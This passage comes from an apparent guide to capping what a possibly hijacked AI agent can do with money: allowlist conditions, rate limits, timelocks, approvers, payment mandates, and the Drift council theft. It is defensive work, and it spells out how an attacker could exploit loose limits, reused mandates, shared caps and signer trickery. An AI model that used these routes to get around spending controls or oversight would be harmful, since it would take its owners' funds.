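Other services have been more willing to consider claims. In April 2026 a customer of the lending service Interlay asked for compensation because faulty price data had led to the forced sale of their collateral. The service's token holders approved the request, which was for a modest amount, by 61% to 39%, according to *Compensation Claim for Wrongful Liquidation Caused by Oracle Failure* (2026). In May 2025 attackers redirected visitors from the exchange Curve's website to a fake one. In *Proposal to Recompensate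 Users Affected by Curve.fi DNS Hijack*, 17 victims asked only for a process to check claims and stated that any payment would remain discretionary.

| Remedy | Who decides | How fast it must happen | Who bears the loss if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin freeze | The issuer, often at the request of police or a court | Before the thief exchanges the tokens, sometimes within minutes | The thief, once the victim gets the tokens back |
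| Card dispute | The bank that issued the card, under the law and network rules | Within 60 days of the statement for US credit card holders | Usually the seller |
| Bank reimbursement in Britain | The banks, under the regulator's rules | Claim within 13 months | The sending and receiving banks |
| Company compensation | The company or its token holders | No fixed deadline | The company or its token holders |
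| Insolvency | A court or liquidator | Claim by the official deadline; payment can take years | Creditors and investors, according to their rank |

Insolvency is the slowest of these, but it can recover a great deal. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX (2026) announced that a payment on 31 July 2026, less than five years later, would bring most customers' total to 105% of the claims the court had approved. To receive it, customers had to prove their identity, submit tax forms and sign up with a payment company. A business whose agent had kept its working capital at FTX would have needed another way to pay its suppliers for most of the period between the collapse and that payment.

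## Limiting what an approved entry allows

Revocation often comes too late to recover funds, so the potential loss depends largely on how much an entry allows before anyone revokes it. The owner can make an entry narrower than an address alone by adding conditions on the function, arguments, price, amount and time.

The agent in the earlier router example had 60,000 USDC in a lending pool, 40,000 in its wallet and permission to trade through an exchange router. Suppose it can give token allowances only to that router. The table shows the most an attacker who controls the agent could take as the owner adds conditions one at a time.

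| Condition added | Most the attacker could take, in USDC |
|---|---|
| None, only the router's address | 100,000 |
| Swap function only | 100,000 |
| Proceeds go to the agent's own wallet | 100,000 |
| Price within 0.5% of an outside reference | 500 for each trade of the full balance, any number of trades |
| At most 10,000 per trade | 50 per trade, any number of trades |
| At most 50,000 traded in any 24 hours | 250 a day |
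| Permission ends after seven days | 1,750 in total |

The rules on the function and the recipient don't lower the figure, because the attacker can switch methods. If the proceeds must go to the agent's wallet, the attacker can still make the agent buy a worthless token from a pool the attacker owns. But the price rule works only with the recipient rule, since a fair price doesn't help the owner if the proceeds go to a stranger.

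### Functions and arguments

Restricting which functions an agent can call removes powers it doesn't need. If the agent only needs to call `approve` on the USDC contract, for example, the owner can leave out `transfer`. *Role Based Access Control Policy*, from Chainlink, a company that supplies data and software to blockchain applications, describes a rule that checks who is calling and which function they are calling, but not the arguments. This is enough for a function that collects the agent's rewards and always pays them to its wallet, but not for `approve`, because an attacker can name their own address as the spender.

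A rule about arguments can fix the spender, the recipient or the tokens. Lido's *ERC20Verifier* documents a contract that does this for investment vaults. The contract checks the caller, the token and the recipient, so a hijacked operator can't send tokens to an unapproved address. But it accepts approvals of any amount. If an approved spender later turns out to be faulty, as the Socket Gateway did, the vault could lose its whole balance of that token.

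Some functions take the data for a second call as one of their arguments, as RubicProxy's did. A rule that checks only the outer call doesn't limit what the inner one does. Unless the policy engine can decode the inner call, the safest rule is to refuse it.

### A minimum price from outside the agent

A price rule takes the choice of a swap's minimum return away from the agent and calculates it from a source the agent doesn't control. If the agent pays in an amount a, the reference price is p units received for each unit paid, and the owner tolerates a shortfall of s, then

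minimum received = a × p × (1 − s)

At 2,500 USDC per ether, a trade of 10,000 USDC should bring in 4 ether. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the rule rejects anything below 3.98 ether.

Such a check is easy to get wrong. ChainSecurity's blockchain code audit, *Code Assessment of the Grove ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2025), examines software through which an automated operator invests money for the project Grove. The software required the operator's chosen minimum to be close to what the trade returned, but never compared the return with what the operator had paid. An operator who sold 100,000 USDC for tokens worth 1,000 USDC could set the minimum to match and pass the check. Grove's developers had found the fault independently and corrected it during the audit.

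The corrected version uses the trading pool's average price over a period the administrator chooses. The average weights each price by how long it lasted, so an attacker who distorts the price for a single transaction barely affects it. The average also lags behind the market, so in a crash, when the owner most wants to sell, the rule may reject legitimate sales.

Grove therefore did not apply this check to withdrawals from trading pools, although a hijacked operator could exploit them. It thought it was more likely to need a quick exit than to face such an attack. That seems reasonable for Grove, because a separate limit caps how much the operator can withdraw from each pool.

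An average price doesn't protect the funds if the attacker owns the pool and has kept the price false for the whole period, so the owner of the funds still needs a list of permitted tokens. Changes to the tolerance also need limits. ChainSecurity's *Steakhouse Box Audit* describes an investment contract whose manager can change the tolerance only after a delay, and never to more than 1%.

### Caps, rate limits and expiry dates

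A cap on each transaction doesn't limit the total, because an attacker can repeat the transaction. A daily cap limits the total for each day, but if a cap of 10,000 resets at midnight, an attacker can take 10,000 at 23:59 and another 10,000 a minute later. A sliding window, such as MetaMask's limit on outflow in any 24 hours, prevents this. Equalify's *Rate limiting design* gives the same reason for using a sliding window, though for a web service rather than payments.

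A sliding window has to remember each recent payment. A *rate limit*, a cap that refills continuously, needs only a few stored numbers, which makes it cheaper to run on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin describes one for LBTC, a token backed by bitcoin, that fits all four of its values into a single storage slot. The usual formula is

available = min(maximum, previous balance + refill rate × time)

The previous balance is what remained of the limit after the last payment, and time is counted from that payment. Suppose the maximum is 50,000 USDC and the limit refills by 10,000 a day. If the agent spends 30,000 from a full limit, it can still spend 20,000. Two days later it can spend 40,000, and from the third day on it can spend the full 50,000.

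An attacker does best by striking when the limit is full. They take the maximum at once, then each refill as it arrives. If it takes a time T to stop them, they can take at most

maximum + refill rate × T

or everything in the account, if that is less. With discovery after six hours, the loss is 50,000 + 10,000 × 0.25 = 52,500. The next table compares this limit with two others.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Maximum 50,000, refill 10,000 a day | Maximum 10,000, refill 10,000 a day | Maximum 50,000, refill 2,000 a day |
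|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 52,500 | 12,500 | 50,500 |
| One day | 60,000 | 20,000 | 52,000 |
| One week | 120,000 | 80,000 | 64,000 |
| 30 days | 350,000 | 310,000 | 110,000 |

The loss depends mostly on the maximum if the owner notices quickly, and mostly on the refill rate if nobody notices for weeks. An agent that pays 50,000 in wages once a month needs a high maximum but can manage with a refill of 2,000 a day. One that pays many small bills can use a low maximum. Even the limit in the middle column allows 20,000 on the first day, twice its daily refill, but the second 10,000 becomes available gradually, which gives the owner time to react.

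An expiry date limits T when nobody notices the theft. If the agent's permission ends after 24 hours, the loss under the first limit can't exceed 60,000, even if the owner is away for a month. But ending a permission doesn't cancel allowances the agent has already granted. ChainSecurity notes that at Grove, tokens approved for Ethena, which issues a dollar token, could still move after the operator lost its role.

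Trading needs a different calculation because each trade returns most of the money. An agent that may trade 1,000,000 USDC a day at prices within 0.5% of the reference can lose 5,000 USDC a day. It can lose that much even if it holds only 100,000, because an attacker can make it trade the same funds back and forth ten times. If the limit refills over the day, up to a maximum of 1,000,000, the attacker can trade the full amount and then the day's refill, so the first day's loss could reach 10,000.

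Parity, a blockchain software company, argues for rate limits on bridges, reporting that those with automatic limits, such as Wormhole and Axelar, haven't had a catastrophic theft since adopting them. Nomad, which had no limit, lost $190 million in 150 minutes. A $10 million limit that refilled at a rate of $10 million a day would have held that loss to about $11 million. The comparison between bridges is weak evidence, since teams that install limits may also be more careful in other ways, but the loss calculation holds as long as the limit works and the attacker can't raise it.

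### Roles for a Safe account

Safe is a smart account that usually requires several owners to sign each transaction. That is too slow for an agent that trades all day, so the owners can attach a contract called the Zodiac Roles Modifier. It lets them give any address, including one that isn't an owner, a role that allows it to act for the Safe within limits. Its developer, Gnosis Guild, released the first version in late 2022 and later rewrote it to support more detailed conditions and spending allowances.

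For the exchange router, the owners might proceed as follows:

1. They create a role called "trader" and assign it to the agent's key.
2. They add the router's address to the role and permit only the swap function.
3. They require the recipient to be the Safe and list the tokens the agent may trade.
4. They set a refilling limit on the amount.

To trade, the agent sends the call to the Roles contract. The contract decodes the arguments and checks them against the role's conditions. If they pass, it has the Safe carry out the trade without the owners' signatures. Zodiac Wiki's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* lists the same layers: addresses, functions, parameter values, and limits on rates and amounts. Owners permit each function individually and can attach a condition to each of its parameters.

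These conditions can cover most of the items in the table at the start of this section, but price is harder to limit. A condition that compares an argument with a fixed number doesn't adjust when the market price changes, so a price rule needs an additional contract that looks up the current price.

The conditions also apply only to whoever uses the role. The Safe's owners can still sign anything, and other ways into an account may have no limits. Halborn's *Smart Contract Assessment* of a different wallet system found that session keys had limits set by the owner, but someone who started a recovery could, after a waiting period, carry out any action with any contract and for any amount.

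### Lists stored as a Merkle tree

A vault that trades on several exchanges may need thousands of permitted actions, and storing each one on a blockchain would be expensive. Some vaults therefore store only a short fingerprint of the whole list, calculated with a *Merkle tree*. *Policy Manager & Merkle Trees*, by the vault software company Veda, explains this method. Veda calls the person or program that invests a vault's money the strategist.

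For a list of four permitted actions, A, B, C and D, software hashes each action to produce the tree's leaves. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, A with B and C with D, and hashes the two results together to produce the root. The vault's manager contract stores the root.

To carry out C, the strategist sends the contract the action and two fingerprints, one for D and one for the pair A and B. The contract hashes C, combines the result with D's fingerprint, and combines that with the fingerprint of the pair. If the result equals the stored root, C must be on the list. If the strategist has changed the recipient in C, the result is different and the contract refuses the call. The fingerprints sent with the action are called a Merkle proof. A proof needs about ten fingerprints for a list of 1,000 actions and about twenty for a list of a million.

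How narrow an entry is depends on the data in its leaf. According to 7 Seas Capital's *BoringVault Protocol Integration*, a tutorial for this type of vault, each outside service needs a small contract called a decoder, which extracts every address from a call. The manager contract includes these addresses when it checks the proof. Mantle's *Merkle Verification* gives a transfer's destination as an example of such an address.

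A leaf can fix addresses, such as the recipient, the tokens and the spender of an allowance, but not amounts. 7 Seas Capital treats checks on arguments other than addresses as optional, so a permitted deposit could be for the vault's entire balance unless the decoder or another contract limits the amount.

Contract code published on Etherscan, a website that displays blockchain records, assigns each strategist a separate Merkle root. An owner could therefore give an AI agent a much shorter list of allowed actions than a human manager. But a reviewer can't tell from the root alone which actions are on the list, or how many a new root would add. Veda lets its customers download a new tree before the contract adopts its root. Superform's *Merkle Trees* describes a similar system for automated programs, in which a new root takes effect only after a mandatory delay, called a timelock. A reviewer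 could use that delay to compare the old and new lists.

### Spark's automated operator

Spark invests money from Sky, which issues USDS, in lending services and elsewhere on several blockchains. An automated program called the ALM Planner decides when to move the money. In its documentation, Spark tells auditors to assume that an attacker has taken complete control of the operator. That assumption would suit an AI agent, although the documentation doesn't describe the planner as one.

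One contract holds all the money, and a separate controller contract offers the operator a fixed set of functions, such as depositing in an approved lending pool. If the operator wants to deposit 10 million USDC, the controller checks that the rate limit for that kind of deposit has at least 10 million available. It then subtracts 10 million from the available amount and instructs the first contract to make the deposit. The first contract also receives the receipt for the deposit, so the operator never has custody of the money or the receipt.

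Spark's limits also serve as its allowlist. If nobody has set a limit for an asset, the controller treats the limit as zero and refuses the call. Spark's governance, a voting process, sets the limits and decides who holds each role. A separate "freezer" can stop the operator in an emergency but can't move money.

A hijacked operator can do some harm even with tiny amounts. The operator must start a waiting period before withdrawing from Ethena's savings token, and each new request restarts the wait for all earlier ones. A hijacked operator could therefore delay a large withdrawal indefinitely by repeatedly requesting the smallest possible amount. Spark's remedy is to freeze the controller and appoint a new operator. Spark also reports that the system has run without fault since November 2024, but that record is stronger evidence about its ordinary operation than about its limits, which matter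 most when someone has hijacked the operator.

ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Permissionless SLL Withdrawals Smart Contracts* (2026) shows how a new feature can make an existing setting dangerous. Spark had designed a backup contract so that customers of its savings vaults could withdraw even if the operator was offline. Anyone could call this contract, which would use the operator's authority to move money from the main contract to the vault. The only technical safeguard on the amount was the rate limit for transfers to each vault, which Spark had set to unlimited for all four vaults on Ethereum at the time of the review.

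An unlimited setting was presumably tolerable while only Spark's operator could use it to return money to Spark's own vaults. With the backup contract in place, the amount returned would depend on each vault's accounting, and Spark can upgrade the vaults. ChainSecurity warned that a vault could then, in theory, take all the money it could reach, regardless of how much Spark owed it. Spark was expected to set finite limits before launching the contract.

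### Mandates and payment tokens

Card payments offer other places to enforce a limit, because several companies handle each payment. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Under version 0.2, a signed document called a *mandate* states what the agent may buy and how it may pay.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If the customer won't be there to approve the purchase, it works as follows:

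1. The customer signs two open mandates, one with conditions for the purchase and one with conditions for the payment, such as a budget and permitted cards.
2. The agent finds tickets, and the seller signs the exact order.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends them on with the customer's open ones.
4. The seller checks the order against the purchase conditions. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment conditions before it releases them.

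AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to make these checks, even if a company uses a language model elsewhere. The screen on which the customer signs can't rely on a language model either. The open mandates name the agent's key, so nobody else can use them. The specification recommends giving them the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. The closed payment mandate contains a fingerprint of the seller's order, so a thief can't use it to pay for something else.

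The open mandates are easier to abuse. A hijacked agent might present the same $1,000 mandate to three sellers at once. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule relies on the same agent that the mandate is meant to restrain. The company that supplies the card details is better placed to enforce the rule because it receives all three requests.

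Conditions also have to be precise enough for code to check. Every new type of condition in AP2 needs a defined format and a procedure for checking it. The customer in the example also wants to be close to the main stage, and somebody would have to translate that into a list of seating areas.

In 2025, the payments company Stripe launched a simpler design called Shared Payment Tokens. Each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. The seller uses it to charge the customer's saved card without seeing the card number. These restrictions limit the damage a seller can do by leaking the token or trying to charge too much.

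Unlike an AP2 purchase mandate, these limits don't describe the goods, so a hijacked agent could order the wrong thing from the permitted seller. They also restrain the agent only if something outside it decides which tokens to issue; otherwise, the agent could request a new token for any seller. Both designs still allow card disputes, so a loose limit is less costly than it would be on a blockchain.

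### Adding up separate limits

Limits on individual entries can add up to far more than the owner intended. Suppose an agent has ten permitted recipients, each with a maximum of 50,000 and a refill of 10,000 a day. In six hours, an attacker could send each recipient the full 50,000 plus 2,500 from the refill, for a total of 525,000. ChainSecurity made the same point about Spark, where each vault had a separate limit but all drew on the same pool of money.

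Adding an overall limit to the individual ones reduces this loss. With a total maximum of 100,000 and a refill of 20,000 a day, an attacker can take at most 105,000 in six hours, whichever recipients they use. The individual limits are still needed because an owner may trust some recipients much more than others. Cantina's *Spark Liquidity Layer* (2024), an earlier audit, recommended that Spark replace its single limit on transfers to other blockchains with one for each blockchain, because their risks differ.

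An attacker can also use up a shared limit. The lending service Suilend had one withdrawal limit for all its customers. Zellic's *Rate limiter can be abused* explains that anyone could exhaust it by repeatedly depositing and withdrawing, which would stop everyone else from taking their money out. Strangers can't do this to an agent's own spending limit, but someone who has hijacked the agent could waste the limit on pointless transactions and block an urgent payment. This is one reason to let the owner pay by another route.

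None of these limits restricts the order of calls, so the agent could still withdraw from a lending pool and then pay the money out, as in the earlier example. A fixed recipient or an overall limit on money leaving the account reduces this risk. Checking the total value of the agent's holdings before and after each transaction would also help, but it requires reliable prices for everything the agent holds.

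### Outflow and exposure

Most caps count money as it leaves, but an agent can put money at risk without spending it. A deposit limit, for example, restricts how fast the agent can add money to a lending pool, but not the total it can hold there. If the agent's deposit allowance starts at its maximum of 50,000 and refills by 10,000 a day, the agent could have 350,000 in one pool after 30 days. All of that is at risk if the pool fails, even though the agent never exceeded its limit.

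An owner can add a ceiling on the position itself:

current position + new deposit ≤ ceiling

A ceiling doesn't replace the rate limit, because an attacker could reach the ceiling in a single transaction. Keone Hon, a co-founder of the blockchain Monad, raised this problem after losses of about $200 million involving the token rsETH in April 2026. OneKey's *Monad Co-founder* gives the example of a lending market that holds $100 million of a token and has a ceiling of $300 million. Someone with $200 million of fraudulent tokens could deposit them all and borrow against them before anyone reacted. Hon proposed making the remaining room under the ceiling available gradually.

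The owner also has to decide how to measure the current position. A pool's reported value can be badly out of date, as it was for lenders to Stream. The agent's deposits minus its withdrawals is a more cautious measure, since it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate.

Incoming funds can also distort a limit. Some operations in Spark's design raise the available amount instead of lowering it, so the worst-case formula holds only if an attacker can't trigger them. ChainSecurity's *Sky Diamond PAU v1.13*, an audit of the system that replaces Spark's controller, reports a medium-severity issue in which anyone can inflate the rate limits by sending in assets. Sky acknowledged the finding but left it open.

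### What precise rules cost

Detailed rules take a lot of work to write. A Merkle-tree vault that may trade any of 20 tokens for any other has 380 possible pairs, so it needs 1,140 leaves if each pair has a separate leaf on each of three exchanges. It also needs a decoder for every service. *Self Audit*, which documents the third update to one set of permissions of the treasury manager karpatkey, lists each token approval and its spender, then each change to the permitted contracts and functions.

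More rules also mean more code that can be wrong. The three most serious findings in ChainSecurity's audit of Grove, all of which Grove corrected, concerned limits on the operator. One was the faulty price check. Another let the operator add money to one trading pool while the controller counted it against a different pool's limit. The third let the operator add money to an old position that no longer met the current price limits.

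Rules can also block legitimate actions. In the system that replaces Spark's controller, two conflicting price conditions prevented withdrawals from a trading pool until Sky fixed them. A limit that was right when governance set it can become too low as a service grows. Alea Research's *[Ethereum] Spark Liquidity Layer* (2025) reproduces a November 2025 proposal to raise two of Spark's limits, on the grounds that nobody had updated them for some time and they might no longer match demand.

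People who run into such obstacles are tempted to remove the limit. Spark's documentation suggests unlimited settings for adding new investments, and a setting meant to be temporary could easily stay in place.

An owner with little time should probably start with the rules that rarely need changing. A rule that proceeds must go to the agent's own wallet stays correct whatever the market does, and an overall cap needs changing only when the business grows. Price tolerances and separate rates for each entry need regular adjustment. If nobody will adjust them, the owner is better off with fewer entries than with a long list of limits too loose to stop anything.

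## Who approves an addition, and how long it must wait

Limits on an allowlist entry offer little protection if anyone can quickly loosen them. An owner therefore has to decide who may add entries or raise limits, and how long each change must wait before it takes effect.

### Five possible approvers

| Approver | What they know | What they risk | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | What the entry is for, but seldom how the code works | Their own money | Themselves |
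| The wallet provider | Frauds and faults seen across many customers | Reputation and business | Every customer who relies on its lists |
| A professional manager | Markets, prices and borrowers | Fees and reputation, sometimes their own money | Every depositor |
| Token holders, by vote | Varies widely | The value of their tokens | Everyone who uses the service, including people who didn't vote |
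| A small committee | Usually the technical details | Reputation, but often little of the money | Everyone who uses the service |

A user who approves entries for their own agent has the best reason to be careful, but often can't judge the contract they're approving. Current wallets don't necessarily give them time to reconsider, either. Circle, for example, mentions no waiting period after the owner confirms a policy change. To add or remove one address in a Circle wallet, the user has to reset the rule for that blockchain and then enter the list again. Between those two steps, the wallet presumably has no address list on that blockchain.

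Providers see more attacks than any single customer, but they rarely accept responsibility for what they approve. Morpho reviews managers who want their vaults listed on its website, then checks the vaults mostly by software. It describes a listing as neither an endorsement nor a risk assessment, and accepts no liability for losses. If Morpho removes a vault from the website, the vault keeps running on the blockchain. An agent that calls the vault's contract directly could keep depositing unless the agent's owner has software that checks the listing.

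Professional managers such as Morpho's curators set a vault's limits and appoint whoever moves the money day to day, according to Morpho's *Curator*. They usually know far more than depositors, but depositors bear most of the losses, as happened to lenders to Stream Finance.

Token holders can overrule a manager, though votes take time and an attacker may be able to buy them, as at Neutron. Stake DAO's *About the Lending Market Adjustment Proposal (LMAP) category* describes saving time by holding a three-day vote while the proposed change waits in a timelock of at least three days. If the vote fails, somebody has to cancel the change before the timelock ends, and a timelock of exactly three days might leave almost no time to do so. A safer design would require a successful vote before the change could take effect.

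A small committee can act faster, and its members can each hold a key so that no one person decides. The number of signatures required affects both how easily an attacker can trick the committee and how easily it can act in an emergency. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of tricking each member, and each member has an 80% chance of being reachable at short notice:

| Signatures required | Chance that the attacker tricks enough members | Chance that enough members are reachable |
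|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94.2% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.1% | 90.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 96.7% |

These figures hold only if the members make mistakes independently. In practice, a request that fools one member will often fool another, so the real chance that a trick succeeds is higher.

When an agent handles only its owner's money, the owner should normally approve additions, with the provider's checks as a filter. For pooled funds, a manager can propose additions, but someone representing the depositors should be able to veto them.

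### What a request should contain

An approver can't judge an entry from a name and an address. Suppose an agent with 100,000 USDC wants to lend some of it in a new pool. A sound request would look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Earn interest on USDC that the agent won't need for three months |
| Functions needed | Approve the exact deposit, deposit, and withdraw to the agent's own wallet |
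| Who can change the contract | A committee that needs three of five signatures, after a delay of 72 hours |
| Worst-case loss | 20,000 USDC, the ceiling on the position |
| Exit time | Usually the same day, but up to seven days when the pool is short of cash |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval |

The table shows that the committee can replace the pool's code in three days, but the agent may need seven to withdraw its money. The owner would not see this problem from a name and address alone. They could refuse the request, or lower the ceiling to an amount they can afford to lose.

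The worst-case loss must be calculated for the whole permitted set, because a new entry may open a route to funds elsewhere. If the request left out the ceiling, the worst-case loss would be 100,000 USDC. For a vault with many depositors, the request should also describe how the operator will handle incidents. Morpho asks prospective managers how they choose price sources, monitor their vaults and handle incidents. It also asks for references it can check.

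The agent can draft a request, but someone else has to verify it, because a hijacked agent would write a persuasive one. The approver should also see the exact change their signature will authorise. An unused approval should expire after a day or two, so that an attacker can't hold it until a convenient moment.

### Slow to widen, quick to narrow

It makes sense to delay additions but not removals, because wrongly removing an entry may cost the agent a few days' income, whereas wrongly adding one can cost everything the agent can reach.

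Morpho's vaults follow this rule closely. A manager submits a change to the vault's contract, where anyone can read it. Once the delay has passed, anyone can carry the change out. Lowering a limit takes effect immediately. While a change is waiting, a *guardian* can cancel it but can't widen permissions. Morpho calls this party the Guardian in the first version of its vaults and the Sentinel in the second.

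The second version changed several of the rules. Morpho's *Timelock* and Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities* describe the differences:

| Rule | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | One for all protected changes, from one day to two weeks after set-up | A separate one for each function, which can be zero |
| Raising a limit | Waits | Waits, if the function has a delay |
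| Lowering a limit | Immediate | Immediate |
| Shortening a delay | Waits for the current delay | Waits for the current delay of that function |
| Lengthening a delay | Immediate | Waits, unless the delay for this action is zero |
| Who can veto | One Guardian, for higher limits, shorter delays and a new Guardian | Any number of Sentinels, for every pending change by the curator |
| Replacing whoever can veto | Waits | Immediate |

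Separate delays let a manager make riskier changes wait longer. Morpho gives the example of a seven-day wait for a new, untested adapter and a one-day wait for a new allocator. An adapter is a contract that connects the vault to an outside lending service. An allocator moves the vault's money among the services the curator has approved, within the curator's limits. Morpho suggests that a bot can hold the allocator role, which makes the role a good model for an AI agent. Someone who hijacks the allocator can invest the money badly but can't add a new place to put it.

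The second version also lets a curator permanently give up the power to make a certain kind of change. The slower rule for lengthening a delay probably exists because a delay that is too long can also do harm, for example by keeping a manager from correcting a mistake.

Morpho's page for managers shows the settings of a vault on Ethereum:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Add an adapter | 3 days |
| Raise a limit | 3 days |
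| Remove an adapter | 7 days |
| Lengthen a delay | 7 days |
| Appoint or remove an allocator | None |
| Change the fees | None |
| Change who may receive withdrawn money | Never possible |

Appointing allocators immediately poses limited risk, since they have to stay within the curator's limits. Immediate fee changes are harder to justify, because depositors could face a higher fee without warning.

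Narrowing should be immediate unless it abandons money. Removing an adapter requires a seven-day wait, but the curator can cut its limit to zero at once, so no new money can go in, and the allocator or a Sentinel can start taking money out. According to Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)*, the adapter should be formally removed only after it is empty. Writing off the vault's claim on a broken market, a related operation, also requires a wait.

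### New payees at exchanges and banks

Exchanges and banks also delay additions, usually calling the delay a holding or cooling-off period. Many crypto exchanges let customers restrict withdrawals to saved addresses, and a new address can't receive money until a day or two after it is saved. A thief who breaks into the account can save an address of their own, but can't use it until the wait is over.

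In Singapore, banks make customers wait 12 hours after activating a new digital security token, the software that confirms their payments, before they can add a payee or raise a transfer limit. It makes sense to apply the wait to both changes, because either can increase what a thief can take. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This spares most customers any delay, but only works if the bank suspects fraud, whereas a fixed wait also applies to payees that look harmless.

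A blockchain timelock is public, so a stranger may notice a bad change. Normally, only the customer and the bank can see a new payee on a bank account, so the customer needs an alert through a channel the thief doesn't control.

An owner can make such a hold less disruptive by allowing small payments during it. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay a new supplier up to 500 USDC immediately and the full amount after 48 hours. As with other separate limits, the owner also needs a combined limit across all new payees.

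### When a delay protects users

A delay doesn't stop a bad change by itself. It protects users only if all of the following are true:

1. They can see the change while it is pending.
2. Somebody competent is watching.
3. That person can veto the change, or users can leave, before it takes effect.
4. Nobody can quickly remove the delay.

Pending changes on Morpho are visible on the blockchain, but not all in the same place. One common adapter has its own timelocks and queue of changes, so software that monitors only the vault would miss changes queued there. Some vaults may have no delays, because Morpho sets none on new version 2 vaults and tells managers to add them in a separate step before accepting deposits. An owner should check a vault's delays on the blockchain before adding it to an agent's allowlist.

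Depositors are unlikely to watch closely. Steakhouse, a company that manages Morpho vaults, notes in *Launching Supervisor v2 and Migration Plan* that someone who checks once a month may miss a pending change. If the delay is three days and a depositor checks every 30 days, the chance that they check during the delay is 10%. With 20 such depositors checking on unrelated days, the chance that at least one checks during the delay is about 88%, but that person must also recognise the danger and be able to act.

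Morpho's Sentinel can veto a change immediately, so one competent Sentinel is more useful than many people who check the vault occasionally. Depositors who disagree with a change can also withdraw. If the vault is short of cash, anyone can make it pull money out of an adapter, for a penalty. If the outside market has no cash either, depositors can take over part of the vault's position in that market. The manager's future decisions then no longer affect them, but they may still have to wait for borrowers to repay.

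Morpho protects the delay fairly well. A curator who wants to reduce a three-day delay to zero must first wait three days. Morpho also states that nobody can change the core code of its version 2 vaults after publication, so an administrator can't remove the rule through an upgrade.

The veto is less secure because the owner of a second-version vault appoints curators and Sentinels, and these appointments take effect immediately, according to Morpho's *Configure Vault V2 Roles*. A thief with the owner's key could dismiss the Sentinel, appoint a new curator and submit a malicious adapter on the same day. With the delays shown above, depositors would still have three days to leave, but nobody could veto the adapter.

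Steakhouse built a contract to close this gap. According to Steakhouse's *Supervisor v2*, the contract takes over the roles of owner and Sentinel and can't remove itself as Sentinel. A change of owner must wait a fixed period that Steakhouse can't shorten. On public vaults, depositors can veto changes of owner and the curator's changes by a vote weighted by deposit size. Removing the guardian also requires a wait, and the guardian can veto its own removal.

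Steakhouse is promoting its own product here, but its criticism of the Sentinel role matches Morpho's documentation. A depositors' vote still has weaknesses, because the largest depositors can outvote everyone else and the vote must finish before the delay ends. A professional guardian might be a quicker alternative, as long as the manager can't dismiss them.

### The theft from Drift

Drift was the largest decentralised exchange for perpetual futures on the Solana blockchain. Its Security Council had five members, and any two could approve an administrative change. In 2026 attackers took control of the exchange through the council. The published accounts don't mention an AI agent, but the theft shows what can happen when an addition takes effect without a delay.

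According to Deloitte Tohmatsu, the attackers posed as a trading firm from autumn 2025, met people connected with Drift at conferences and deposited more than $1 million. In March they created 750 million units of a worthless token, CarbonVote Token (CVT). They put a few thousand dollars into a trading pool for it, then traded with themselves to keep the price near $1.

They also tricked council members into signing transactions that looked routine. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) describes how this let the attackers obtain approvals weeks before using them. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that they had two members' signatures by 23 March. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, which made those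 signatures useless, but by 30 March the attackers had collected enough new ones.

The 27 March change also left the council without a timelock. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) and Halborn both describe this as the removal of an existing delay. On 1 April the attackers acted:

1. At about 16:05 UTC they submitted two signed transactions, which gave them administrative control of Drift.
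2. They listed CVT as collateral and made Drift take its price from a source they controlled.
3. They raised the withdrawal limits.
4. They deposited 500 million CVT, which Drift valued at about $500 million.
5. They borrowed against it and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

BlockSec puts the loss at $285.3 million, based on the account that received the withdrawals. Drift (2026) puts users' losses at $295.4 million. Drift used users' balances when it halted the exchange, which accounted for withdrawals by people unconnected with the attackers, and valued those balances at pre-theft prices.

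Listing a new token as collateral works like adding an entry to an allowlist, because anyone who holds the token can then borrow other customers' money against it. At Drift the listing took effect at once, so the attackers finished their withdrawals before anyone could object or users could take their own money out. Drift halted the exchange at 18:31 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the attackers took control.

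The Wormhole bridge delayed two of the attackers' transfers, of about 59 bitcoin and 558 ether in token form, until late July. The delay gave investigators months to try to recover these funds, which were a small part of the total.

### Whether a delay could stop an attacker with full control

A timelock on the council would have applied to the attackers' takeover, because they gained full administrative control through a council transaction. They could have ignored or removed a delay only after gaining that control. BlockSec's reconstruction shows that the second transaction both approved the transfer of control and carried it out. With a timelock, the transfer would have had to wait in public and happen in a later transaction.

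A 24-hour delay would have given Drift time to respond. When money was disappearing, Drift halted the exchange within two and a half hours. A pending transfer of control is less conspicuous, but the delay would have allowed nearly ten times as long. An automatic alert could also easily have flagged the recipient, which was an unfamiliar address.

The location of the delay matters, though. A delay on only the council's transactions would have protected users before the transfer but not afterwards, because the attackers would no longer have needed the council. If Drift's own contract had delayed new collateral and higher limits, even a legitimate administrator would have had to wait, and users would have had a second chance to notice.

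The objection holds for delays that an administrator can switch off. Drift's delay disappeared during a planned change of its council. Morpho requires a wait before a delay can be shortened, but that rule would help in such a case only if it also covered replacing the whole council. Otherwise, an administrator could move control to a new council with no delay.

Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends delays of 24 to 72 hours for critical operations, at least three of five signatures, and a ban on durable nonces for important transactions. It also suggests having different people list new collateral, choose its price source and set its limits. Drift has made timelocks, alerts and a dedicated device for each signer conditions of reopening.

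### When a fix is urgent

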